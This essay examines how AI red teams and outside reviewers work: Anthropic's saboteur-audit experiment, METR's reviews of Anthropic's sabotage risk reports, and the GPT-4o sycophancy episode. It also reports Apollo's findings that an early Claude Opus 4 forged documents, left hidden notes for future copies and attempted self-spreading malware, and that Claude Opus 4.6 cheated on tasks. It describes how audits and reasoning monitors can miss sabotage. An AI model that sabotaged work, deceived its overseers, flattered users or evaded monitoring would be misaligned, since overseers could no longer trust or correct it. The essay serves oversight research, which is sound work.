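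They made three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal affairs. They instructed a model to sabotage work for Anthropic, recorded what it did, and removed the instructions and its private planning from the records. They then trained the saboteurs on what remained. One saboteur was trained on records of blatant damage, such as deleted files. The other two were trained on records from a model told to be subtle, and one of these was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing the company behave unethically. The remaining two of the five models were harmless. One was the starting model, and the other had additional training on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.

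In the audit, an AI agent first tested each of the five models with the settings Anthropic would use for a real release, starting from about 700 instructions and producing about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, without knowing the answers.

Bowman classified all five models correctly. He estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic, and said he "would try hard to block broad deployment". His estimate was below 50% for each harmless model, though both worried him. One, acting as a monitor, had written a clearly false and misleading report. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but five models are too few to estimate how often the audit would fail.

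The automated auditor caught only the blatant saboteur on its own. For the other two, it produced transcripts containing clear sabotage and nearly always scored and described them correctly. But its overall summaries omitted the incidents, and the average scores didn't reveal them because all the models behaved somewhat erratically across thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores, and a category for bizarre behaviour was particularly useful.

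An outside evaluator given only the summaries and average scores would have missed two of the three saboteurs, however independent she was. With the transcripts, she might have done as well as Bowman, or she might have needed his experience of how ordinary Claude models misbehave. It is unclear which, because the test's only human auditor was an employee.

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy in some respects. They did not train the saboteurs to hide, and all three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. A model that performed only slightly below its ability, or behaved well whenever it recognised a test, would be much harder to catch. In one respect the task was harder than a real audit, because the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If they had behaved as well as the released models, the automated scores alone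 would have exposed all three saboteurs.

Anthropic also designed the test, made the saboteurs, supplied the auditor and reported the result. Bowman, one of the paper's authors, led the work on the pilot sabotage report, which relied on audits of this kind. Another author, Hubinger, heads the Alignment Stress-Testing team. They may have chosen saboteurs they expected the audit to catch, without meaning to make it look good. In their favour, they published the less flattering half of the result, the automated auditor's failure. An outside body could check the other half by training its own saboteurs and submitting them to the same audit.

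Bowman's remark about blocking deployment is encouraging, but he had nothing to lose by making it. No customer was waiting for any of the five models, and he knew that some of them might be saboteurs. An auditor in a real release starts out expecting the model to be fine, and would have to recommend blocking it to colleagues who had spent months on it.

### Two reviews of the pilot sabotage report

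Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, an outside organisation, both reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report, which allows a rare comparison of employed and outside reviewers.

| | Internal review | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to Anthropic | Employees | No financial relationship, but a confidentiality agreement |
| Access | The same information as the report's authors | The full report, a draft of the internal review, other internal material and answers to questions |
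| Checks | Checked facts and reanalysed many results | Asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, then interviewed one employee |
| Verdict on the risk | Agreed | Agreed |
| Objections | Disputed some of the framing, and doubted some arguments and evidence | Three significant issues and nine minor ones in the final version |

The difference in access was smaller than usual. METR saw all the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and it shared a messaging channel with Anthropic's staff. It also received sample data from the alignment tests and internal evidence on whether the model had crossed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. Still, METR had to ask for much of what it got, while Anthropic's technical staff could already read the full report. Bowman recalled that it took several attempts to work out which files METR should see and what it should ask for.

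METR's most consequential contribution was to ask Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not penalised its models during training for writing down bad intentions in their reasoning. Monitors often look for such intentions in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A model penalised for writing them down may learn to leave them out while still acting on them, and the monitors would see nothing wrong.

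Anthropic at first indicated that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it and found that the amount may not have been negligible. In the final report, Anthropic acknowledged internal miscommunications, which became clear only because of METR's questions. It revised parts of the report and said that the work with METR had accelerated some changes in its practices.

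This is the best evidence in the two reviews for the value of outsiders. Many employees could have looked up how Anthropic trained the model, but a false belief about it persisted inside the company until someone outside asked for specifics. METR had used a similar list of assumptions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, so it came to Anthropic with questions it had developed elsewhere. An employee could have asked the same thing, but she would have been less likely to if she believed she already knew the answer.

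The discovery also depended on access to evidence in Anthropic's records, which METR needed Anthropic's staff to search. METR could not have established the facts by testing the model from outside. An outside reviewer who asked the same question without a right to an answer would have had only a suspicion.

METR had less success in checking whether the answers were true. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. A single interview could miss a misunderstanding that affected only one team, and an employee who expected trouble might not volunteer. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model than into the previous one. Employees were better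 placed to check such facts, and the Stress-Testing team's review included a fact check.

METR's three remaining significant objections were about reasoning more than missing facts. It thought the model might conceal a bad goal without any written reasoning about how to do so, and that the model's ability to recognise tests might affect the results more than Anthropic believed. It also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning a future model's training data. METR did not think any of these objections overturned the conclusion, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

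An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, which later fell to three and nine. Because METR also added some issues between drafts, the net drop of 11 does not show how many Anthropic resolved. Anthropic addressed many of METR's points and, on METR's advice, told readers more about the evidence behind some of the passages it had removed. It did not act on others. In the final report, for instance, Anthropic still treats the hidden-objective exercises as evidence that the audit can detect misalignment, despite METR's doubts. Bowman and colleagues wrote that more discussion and time could have resolved some of the disagreements.

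The two favourable verdicts support Anthropic's conclusion less strongly than two separate investigations would have. METR had the internal team's draft from early in its own work, and a few METR staff had already commented informally on early drafts of the report itself. Both groups also started from Anthropic's list of dangers and largely from Anthropic's evidence, so they could easily have missed the same thing.

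### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

In early 2026, METR reviewed another of Anthropic's sabotage reports, this one on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

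Some of METR's most telling objections required no special access. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and it cited this as evidence that the model's abilities were limited. METR compared this with the model's system card, which Anthropic had already published. According to the card, three of the 16 had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

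The five may have misunderstood the question, in which case it was right to ask again. But METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic went back only to the people who had said yes, it also could have corrected only mistaken yes answers. A reviewer who relies on employees' opinions is exposed to the employees' incentives, even if she has none of her own.

METR also noticed that the new report left out a condition from the 2025 report. Anthropic had made its earlier conclusion depend on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since a developer with weaker safeguards might give the model more chances for sabotage. METR argued that the new report should include this condition.

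Other parts of the review depended on private answers to more than two dozen questions. The answers sometimes reassured METR. It had been significantly worried that training tasks might reward a model for seeking power, but it downgraded this to a minor issue after Anthropic described its automated scans of the tasks and some human checks. The scans had failed on 4% of the tasks, but a basic human review suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest.

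Other answers made METR more doubtful. Anthropic disclosed that one of its covert sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that the published score probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability, but slightly increased its expectation that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Details of how Anthropic had scaled up and changed the training also led METR to conclude that good behaviour by the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, was not strong evidence about the new one. Greater access therefore doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more sympathetic to the developer or more critical of it.

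While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because METR used different infrastructure for the two models and did not look for cheating in exactly the same way. But it gave METR independent evidence for doubting the developer's account of the model, which a reviewer who only reads documents would lack.

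METR had two weeks, from February 11 to 25, to produce a first draft of its review. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the review in response. One of these was that Anthropic had attributed the danger of misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, although it could also arise earlier in training. METR mostly agreed in the February version with Anthropic's claim that its standard training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and agreed without that qualification in the March version.

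METR (2026) published both versions on March 12, with a list of the differences. This improved on the pilot, where readers learned how many issues an earlier draft contained but not what happened to each one. Anthropic had kept a general right to veto publication of the review because the two organisations were still testing the process, but it did not use the veto. The only redaction was to one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about the training. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

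By the time of METR's review, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that experience. Anyone reviewing the model before its release would not have had this reassurance, so they might have reached a less favourable verdict from the same evidence. They would also have had less time to examine it.

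In May, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's case on automated research. This makes it less likely that METR's two favourable verdicts on Anthropic came from reluctance to upset a developer whose cooperation it needed. The review drew partly on METR's own earlier research, which had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic used. But one critical review does not prove that METR would be as blunt if a launch depended on its conclusion.

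### What a fair comparison would need

The two reviews of the pilot report show that an outside organisation can find a mistake that employees with better access missed. But they cannot show which kind of reviewer finds more, because nobody knows how many faults the report contained. If METR listed 12 issues and an employed team listed six, METR might have been more perceptive, or the employees might have resolved the others informally before anyone wrote them down.

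Agreement about the risk is also weak evidence of how well either group reviews. If the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, a careless reviewer and a careful one would both have agreed that the risk was low. A harder case, in which the right answer was to hold the model back, would be a better test of both groups.

To compare employed and outside reviewers fairly, a separate group could plant errors in several risk reports. Some errors would be detectable only from internal records, some would follow from a belief common in the company, and some could be spotted by any careful reader. Other reports would be left unaltered, so that reviewers who object to everything do not seem perceptive. Employees and outsiders of similar skill would then review the reports, with half of each group getting full access and half getting only the public version. All reviewers should have the same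 amount of time, and nobody should read another group's draft.

Comparing employees with outsiders who have the same level of access would show the effect of employment, and comparing people with different levels of access within each group would show the effect of access. It would also help to include people who used to work for the developer and now work for an evaluator, because they have probably kept many of their former colleagues' assumptions but no longer depend on the company for their pay. If they missed the same faults as current employees, those assumptions would be a more likely cause than dependence on the company.

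Such a test would have to be fairly large. If employees find 50% of the planted faults and outsiders find 70%, a standard statistical calculation shows that each group would need to face about 93 faults to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten faults in each report, that means nine or ten reviews per group, and more in practice, because a team that misses one fault is likely to miss similar ones. Few organisations have people who can do this work, so several developers would probably have to take part.

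Reproducing the pressure of a real release would be harder. Employees who know they are in an experiment have no bonus or friendship at risk, and outsiders have no access to lose. The test would therefore measure what reviewers can find, and could overestimate what they would report. The organisers could make it more realistic by hiding the planted errors in a report due to go to the decision-makers, if the reviewers had agreed in advance to occasional tests of this kind.

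A single developer could try this on a small scale with its next risk report. It would ask someone outside the drafting team to insert five errors, and that person would have to remove them before the chief executive read the report. The developer would give the employed and outside reviewers the same text and deadline, and neither group would see the other's draft until both had finished.

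## Red teams that can only advise

At most developers, the red team only advises the decision-maker, who is usually the chief executive or a few senior staff. The developer can therefore release a model even after the team has clearly reported a serious fault. People disagree about whether this is a weakness to fix or the right arrangement.

### The argument for advice without a veto

Supporters of advisory red teams argue first that this arrangement makes responsibility clear. If one person, such as the chief executive, decides, everyone knows whom to blame when a release goes wrong, so that person has a reason to read the red team's memo carefully. If the red team also had a veto, the chief executive could say afterwards that the team had cleared the model, and the team could say that it had only checked for the faults on its list.

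This works only if somebody can hold the decision-maker to account. A board that wanted the revenue may forgive a chief executive who overruled a warning, and the people a model harms usually have no say in whether he keeps his job. Advice can also make it less clear who is responsible. A chief executive who has consulted a red team can describe the release as reviewed even if the reviewers objected, and the reviewers may feel that their duty ended when they gave their advice.

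Advisers may also speak more freely. A red teamer who can block a launch will hear from its supporters before she writes anything down, and she may keep quiet about a doubt she thinks has a one-in-five chance of being right. In an advisory memo, she can include the doubt and the odds because the memo can't block the launch by itself.

But a chief executive can easily dismiss a warning that the red team risks little by giving. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, makes this objection precise by modelling an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't, cannot prove it, and faces no penalty for exaggerating. Suppose an AI model's risk is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and the chief executive knows that the red team would like him to treat every risk as 10 points higher than it is. If he took the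 team's figures at face value, the team would add 10 points, so he would subtract 10, and the team would then add more.

In this example the team can credibly send at most two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". The chief executive assumes the risk is in the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for the lower message and 65 for the higher one. When the true risk is exactly 30, the team wants him to act as though it were 40. That is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so the team is indifferent between the two messages. If the team's bias were 25 points or more, he would not believe any message it could send.

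The model applies to opinions that nobody can check. A transcript in which an AI system gives working instructions for a weapon is convincing no matter who produced it. Criticism of a safety argument is harder to verify, because the chief executive can follow the logic but must rely on the critic's judgement of how much a gap matters.

Taking away a red team's veto removes one reason to pressure its members, but they can still annoy the person who decides their pay. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes a laboratory experiment in which Ethan Burris of the University of Texas found that leaders often react badly to the suggestion that their favoured course has problems.

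The last part of the argument is that someone has to weigh a model's faults against its benefits to users. Every model has faults, so a red team that could stop any release in which it found one would stop them all. Red teamers focus on the faults, so a decision-maker who hears from the red team, the engineers and the customers is better placed to weigh both.

He is also comparing gains that go largely to his company with harms that fall largely on other people. He sees the gains in sales forecasts and user ratings, while the evidence of harm may be a tester's unease, which is hard to weigh against a percentage. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025.

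### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

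OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes it helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, with generally good results, and gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Staff who knew the company's rules for model behaviour also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Some of them said the behaviour felt slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems but had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

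The company therefore had two favourable sets of numbers and vague discomfort from a few people. It chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

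The testers were not strictly a red team, because OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and this was a routine update. But they were in the same position as an advisory red team, and what happened supports the objection about measurable benefits. The user ratings were also a poor check for sycophancy in particular, because people often like flattery and could be expected to rate a sycophantic model well.

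It is less clear that the testers' advice, as given, should have decided the matter. "Slightly off" could describe almost any change of personality, and a company that cancelled every update on that basis would release few of them. A better response would have been to delay for a few days and ask the testers for examples. If someone had then read 50 conversations and found that the model agreed with the user in nearly all of them, the company would have had a specific problem to consider and a measure of how often it occurred.

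OpenAI changed its rules afterwards. Its safety review had let some tests block a launch, mostly those for direct harm by malicious users, but had used results on deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. The company now promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measures or testers' impressions even when user trials looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers.

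This gives the testers' views more weight without giving them a veto, since someone else at OpenAI still judges whether an impression is serious enough. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and does not identify who decided to launch, so an outsider cannot tell whether one person was answerable for the mistake.

### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

A month later, Anthropic published a much more explicit warning. It had hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version deceived strategically more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. It also sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions.

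Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice and the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised against deploying the version to customers or inside the company, because the model schemed so often when deception was useful.

Anthropic printed Apollo's summary, including the advice, in the system card for the finished model and responded to it. The findings largely matched what Anthropic's own staff had seen. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to a fault it had not yet fixed in the early version. That version was too ready to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model for a task. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some used obviously invented company names, so Anthropic doubted that they measured the absolute level of risk. It still called the increase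 over the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4 further and released it without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audits and concluded from them that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it strange not to bring Apollo back for the final tests. The same commenter thought the system card was good overall and considered developers that disclose no such risks far worse.

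Anthropic released a different model from the one Apollo had objected to, so it did not ignore the advice. But its staff already knew about the problem and might have fixed it without Apollo, so the release does not show that the advice worked.

The missing test matters because Anthropic said the obedience fault accounted for the findings "largely but not entirely". An obvious fault can hide a smaller one with similar symptoms. If excessive obedience caused 90 of 100 deceptive responses, for example, fixing it would leave the other ten, and running Apollo's tests on the final model would have been a direct way to look for them. An adviser can guard against this by adding a condition to its advice, such as "do not deploy until somebody has repeated these tests on the new version". The developer can still refuse, but it has to refuse a specific request.

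### Experiments on assigned opposition

Unlike the GPT-4o testers, a red team's members are assigned to disagree. Researchers have studied for more than 50 years whether people listen to assigned critics. Most of the experiments use one of two techniques. In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup criticises the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also offer a rival plan based on contrary assumptions.

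In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had 120 MBA students work on a business case in groups. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and others talked until they reached a consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of both kinds of opposition groups higher than those of the consensus groups, and the assumptions from dialectical inquiry higher than those from devil's advocacy. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

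Opposition seems to help by drawing out what individual members know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared groups' recommendations with those of their own members. Groups using either opposition technique did better than their best member, while consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average member.

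In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) obtained similar results with fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning, which suggests that the students' results were not simply due to inexperience. The managers also made better and faster decisions as they gained experience with the techniques. Like the students, they were less willing to accept a decision that someone had opposed, which suggests that a red team can be unpopular even when it improves a decision.

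That resentment did not appear in every experiment. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, reran the 1986 design with a computer business game instead of a written case, partly to avoid relying on judges. They used 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Participants were more satisfied with the two adversarial methods than with consensus, and many found dialectical inquiry exhilarating. Groups using dialectical inquiry also spent more on factories and research, but that does not show they made better decisions. With only two groups of managers for each method, the experiment provides little evidence about managers in particular.

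Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with an "expert" approach, in which people receive a recommended plan and no criticism of it. Devil's advocacy led to better results than the expert approach, while dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over it. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) later reviewed 52 studies. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, but case and field studies in real organisations support dialectical inquiry.

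### Assigned and sincere dissent

The research discussed so far compares assigned opposition with little or no opposition. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, compared it with opposition from people who actually disagreed, and reached a much less favourable conclusion about assigned opposition.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her own description of the work. In one experiment, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the other three members were scripted. Two of them always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely favoured a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter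 and the devil's advocate used the same words.

Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent generally had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons why their original view was right.

People don't seem to dismiss a devil's advocate only because they doubt that she believes what she is saying. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what groups knew about a devil's advocate's real opinion. Some groups didn't know it, some knew that she privately agreed with the majority, and some knew that she believed everything she was arguing. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference.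 Only sincere dissent from someone who had not been assigned the role led to more solutions and more creative ones.

This result is discouraging for red teams, whose members are paid to object. If it carries over, a red teamer who is convinced a filter will fail may persuade her colleagues less than an engineer who says the same thing unasked.

This finding may carry over only partly to red teams. The scripts had to keep the arguments identical to isolate the effect of the role, so the devil's advocate could not benefit from preparing. In the experiments by Schweiger and his co-authors, critics looked for weaknesses themselves and the group had to deal with what they found. Red teamers also look for weaknesses themselves, and they bring evidence that nobody else in the room has seen. Nemeth also counted thoughts and solutions, but a group can have many thoughts about a filter without noticing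 that it fails.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) also supports the advantage of real disagreement, using different measures and participants. Its experiment placed 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that favours the option they already prefer. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did. The members' confidence was an important part of the explanation.

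Real and assigned dissent can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups that repeatedly decided whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups were less inclined to persist when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. A developer could apply this by choosing red teamers who already doubt the case for release, instead of assigning the role to whoever is free.

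Intelligence agencies have widely adopted such techniques with little testing. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that no US agency they asked about routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. They also noted academic studies in which a devil's advocate had increased people's confidence in the view they already held. However, Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, rated the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong after a systematic review based on a sample of more than 2,000 studies. *Improving deliberation* finds some support for full red teams from mock trials and war games, but little general evidence that red teams improve group decisions.

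### How a release meeting differs

Fjermestad points out that the groups in these experiments were mostly students, but their age is probably not the main problem, since managers behaved similarly in several studies. A bigger difference is that the groups had no boss, and Fjermestad identifies leadership as the factor missing from the experiments. In a release meeting, the chief executive may have made his preference known weeks earlier, and his is the only opinion the red team has to change.

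The people at that meeting have also worked on the model for months and will see each other again the next day. The lower acceptance that Schweiger and his co-authors measured could therefore do more harm in a company than in a laboratory, where a student who resents the devil's advocate can go home. A product manager who resents the red team can leave it out of the next planning meeting.

In many of the experiments everyone read the same case, whereas people at a release meeting know different things, and this difference also favours red teams. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues came closer to a release meeting in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, where 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had only some of the facts, and the group had to combine them to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite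 hardly ever succeeded. Groups that began with a disagreement succeeded more often, even if nobody had favoured the best candidate. On this evidence, a red team can be useful even when it is wrong, because answering it forces other people to say what they know.

Together, the experiments give a developer reason to expect an advisory red team to improve the discussion. They give much less reason to expect its advice to change a determined leader's decision, and none of them measured whether it would.

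### Warnings in aviation, intelligence and policing

After terrorists bombed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team to try to get weapons and fake bombs past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in May 2003 that the team had succeeded up to 90% of the time. He said that the agency did little with the results, and that managers told the team not to write up some of its findings or return to certain airports where it had found serious weaknesses.

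Dzakovic had taken his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. In 2003 the Office announced that an official investigation had found that gross mismanagement of the red team had created a substantial and specific danger to the public. That finding supports much of his account, but it falls short of the deliberate suppression he alleged. Heeding the team also might not have prevented the attacks of September 11, 2001. The rules then allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so even perfect screening might have let the hijackers' knives through.

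Ipcha Mistabra, the unit that Israeli military intelligence created after the surprise attack of 1973, had been arguing against prevailing assessments for decades when Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. In a February 2025 summary of its own investigations, the army concluded that its intelligence staff had misjudged Hamas for years and had considered a large-scale invasion unrealistic. According to Israeli press accounts, the head of the unit warned senior officers in the weeks before October 7 that an attack was possible. Without the text of those warnings, it is hard to tell whether they described anything like what happened.

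If the press accounts are right, one reason the warnings had little effect may be the unit's purpose. A unit ordered to argue the opposite of every assessment will disagree whatever the facts are, so its disagreement on any one question is uninformative. Listeners have to judge the argument on its merits, and busy ones may not. A red team can reduce this problem by agreeing openly when it finds nothing wrong, and by marking which objections it believes and how strongly. Nemeth's second experiment suggests this may not be enough, because it did not help when people knew the devil's advocate was sincere.

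Axon, the company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outsiders who could only advise. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so. In 2022 the board spent months on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers and voted eight to four against even a limited trial with police. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones to stop school shootings.

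Nine board members resigned in June 2022 and explained why in a public statement. Axon paused the project around the same time. The members had no power to stop it, but their resignations drew more news coverage than their vote had. Axon did not follow the advice on facial recognition indefinitely. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces.

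### Counting the false alarms

People remember ignored warnings that proved right more easily than they remember false alarms. They know about the FAA's red team because of September 11, and reporters looked for Ipcha Mistabra's memos because of October 7. Warnings that come to nothing rarely lead to an inquiry. In the spring of 1973, for example, the Israeli army made expensive preparations for an Egyptian attack that did not come for another five months. That alarm is much less famous than the failure that followed.

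Suppose a red team reviews 200 releases and objects to 20, and the developer overrules it every time. Four of the 20 cause serious harm, so the red team's objections were right one time in five. But investigators find an ignored memo in each of the four files, and the public concludes that the red team is always right. To judge the team fairly, somebody would also have to read the other 16 memos and check how many of the 180 releases it accepted caused serious harm.

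A red team whose objections prove right one time in five may still have a good record. If each delay costs $5 million and each accident costs $100 million, heeding all 20 objections would cost $100 million and prevent $400 million of harm. If an accident cost only $20 million, the same policy would prevent $80 million of harm, less than the delays cost. An objection can also be reasonable even if the release goes well. A red team that gives each of ten releases a 10% chance of failure expects nine to go well.

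Advice that people follow causes a similar difficulty. Axon took the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras in 2019, so nobody knows whether the results would have been bad or harmless. Cases such as these can show how advice fails, but not how often it does.

### Giving advice more weight

Even if a red team can only advise, the developer can make its advice harder to ignore. The usual ways are to reply to the advice in writing, record objections that were overruled, give the team direct access to the board, and publish the advice.

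In a written reply, the decision-maker or someone acting for him accepts each finding, accepts part of it or rejects it, and gives reasons. Written replies keep findings from being ignored. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each one addressed to the department within 90 days. The board has long reported that recipients adopt around four in five of its recommendations. However, it also has expert investigators, public reports and the authority that comes from a recent crash, so nobody can attribute its success to the replies alone. In AI, the evidence is limited to one or two cases, such as Anthropic's revisions of its risk reports in response to METR's written points.

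A reply such as "We have noted this concern and consider the residual risk acceptable" is empty because it would fit any finding. A useful rule is that decision-makers who reject a finding must state what evidence would change their minds. In the GPT-4o case, that evidence might have been the model agreeing with users' false statements at a certain rate, which someone could have measured before the launch.

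A record of overruled objections lists each objection, who overruled it, on what grounds, and what the red team expected to happen. Its main use is to let the company later count false alarms as well as missed warnings. No published study compares developers that keep such a record with those that don't. The nearest evidence is from weather forecasting, where Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. But forecasters learn the outcome the next day, hundreds of times a year. A red team with 20 overruled objections a year, some about dangers that take years to appear, would learn much more slowly.

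The record also changes the incentives of whoever overrules the red team. A chief executive who signs his name next to a specific objection cannot later say that nobody warned him, which gives the argument about responsibility some practical force. The drawback is that a list of dangers the company knew about and accepted would help anyone suing it, so its lawyers may advise against keeping one or encourage red teamers to write vaguely.

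Direct access to the board lets the red team raise an objection with directors without permission from the executives it criticises. Unlike a written reply, it involves people who can overrule the chief executive. The bank studies support a direct line to the board, but the experiment on internal auditors raises doubts about it. Access can affect a release only if it comes before the launch.

Publication means releasing the red team's findings, or an accurate account of them, outside the company. It informs customers, regulators and rival experts, who do not depend on the chief executive's goodwill. For example, because Anthropic published Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, outsiders could see that nobody had repeated the tests on the final model and could ask why. Publication works better if readers know what the reviewer saw. In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) separated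 public from private evidence and disclosed that it had read five passages missing from the public version.

Research on disclosure in other fields is less encouraging than these examples. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the data and attributed the apparent fall in illness to an earlier salmonella outbreak. Posting grades may therefore have raised inspection scores more than it improved food safety, and a developer that publishes its red team's findings could similarly learn to produce findings that look good.

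Red teamers may also soften their words if they expect the public to read them, which would undermine the candour that is supposed to be an advantage of advice. One compromise is to give the decision-maker the complete memo immediately and publish it some months later, with any redactions marked. The red team can then write for a reader who needs to know everything, and the decision-maker knows that others will eventually read the memo too.

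## Red teams that can block or delay a release

A chief executive can still release a model after answering the red team's memo in writing and showing it to the board. To prevent this, a developer has to give someone else the power to stop the release. This power has several levels, and the red team usually doesn't hold it.

### Grades of blocking power

The strongest blocking power is a final veto, which nobody else in the company can overrule. If the red team objects, the company cannot release the model until the team changes its mind.

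The power to delay a release for a fixed period, such as 14 days, is much weaker than the power to block it, because the decision-maker can go ahead once the period ends. Britain's House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year but cannot defeat them. A delay gives engineers time to fix the fault and critics time to persuade others. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models in research is different because it applies to every new model, whether or not anyone objects.

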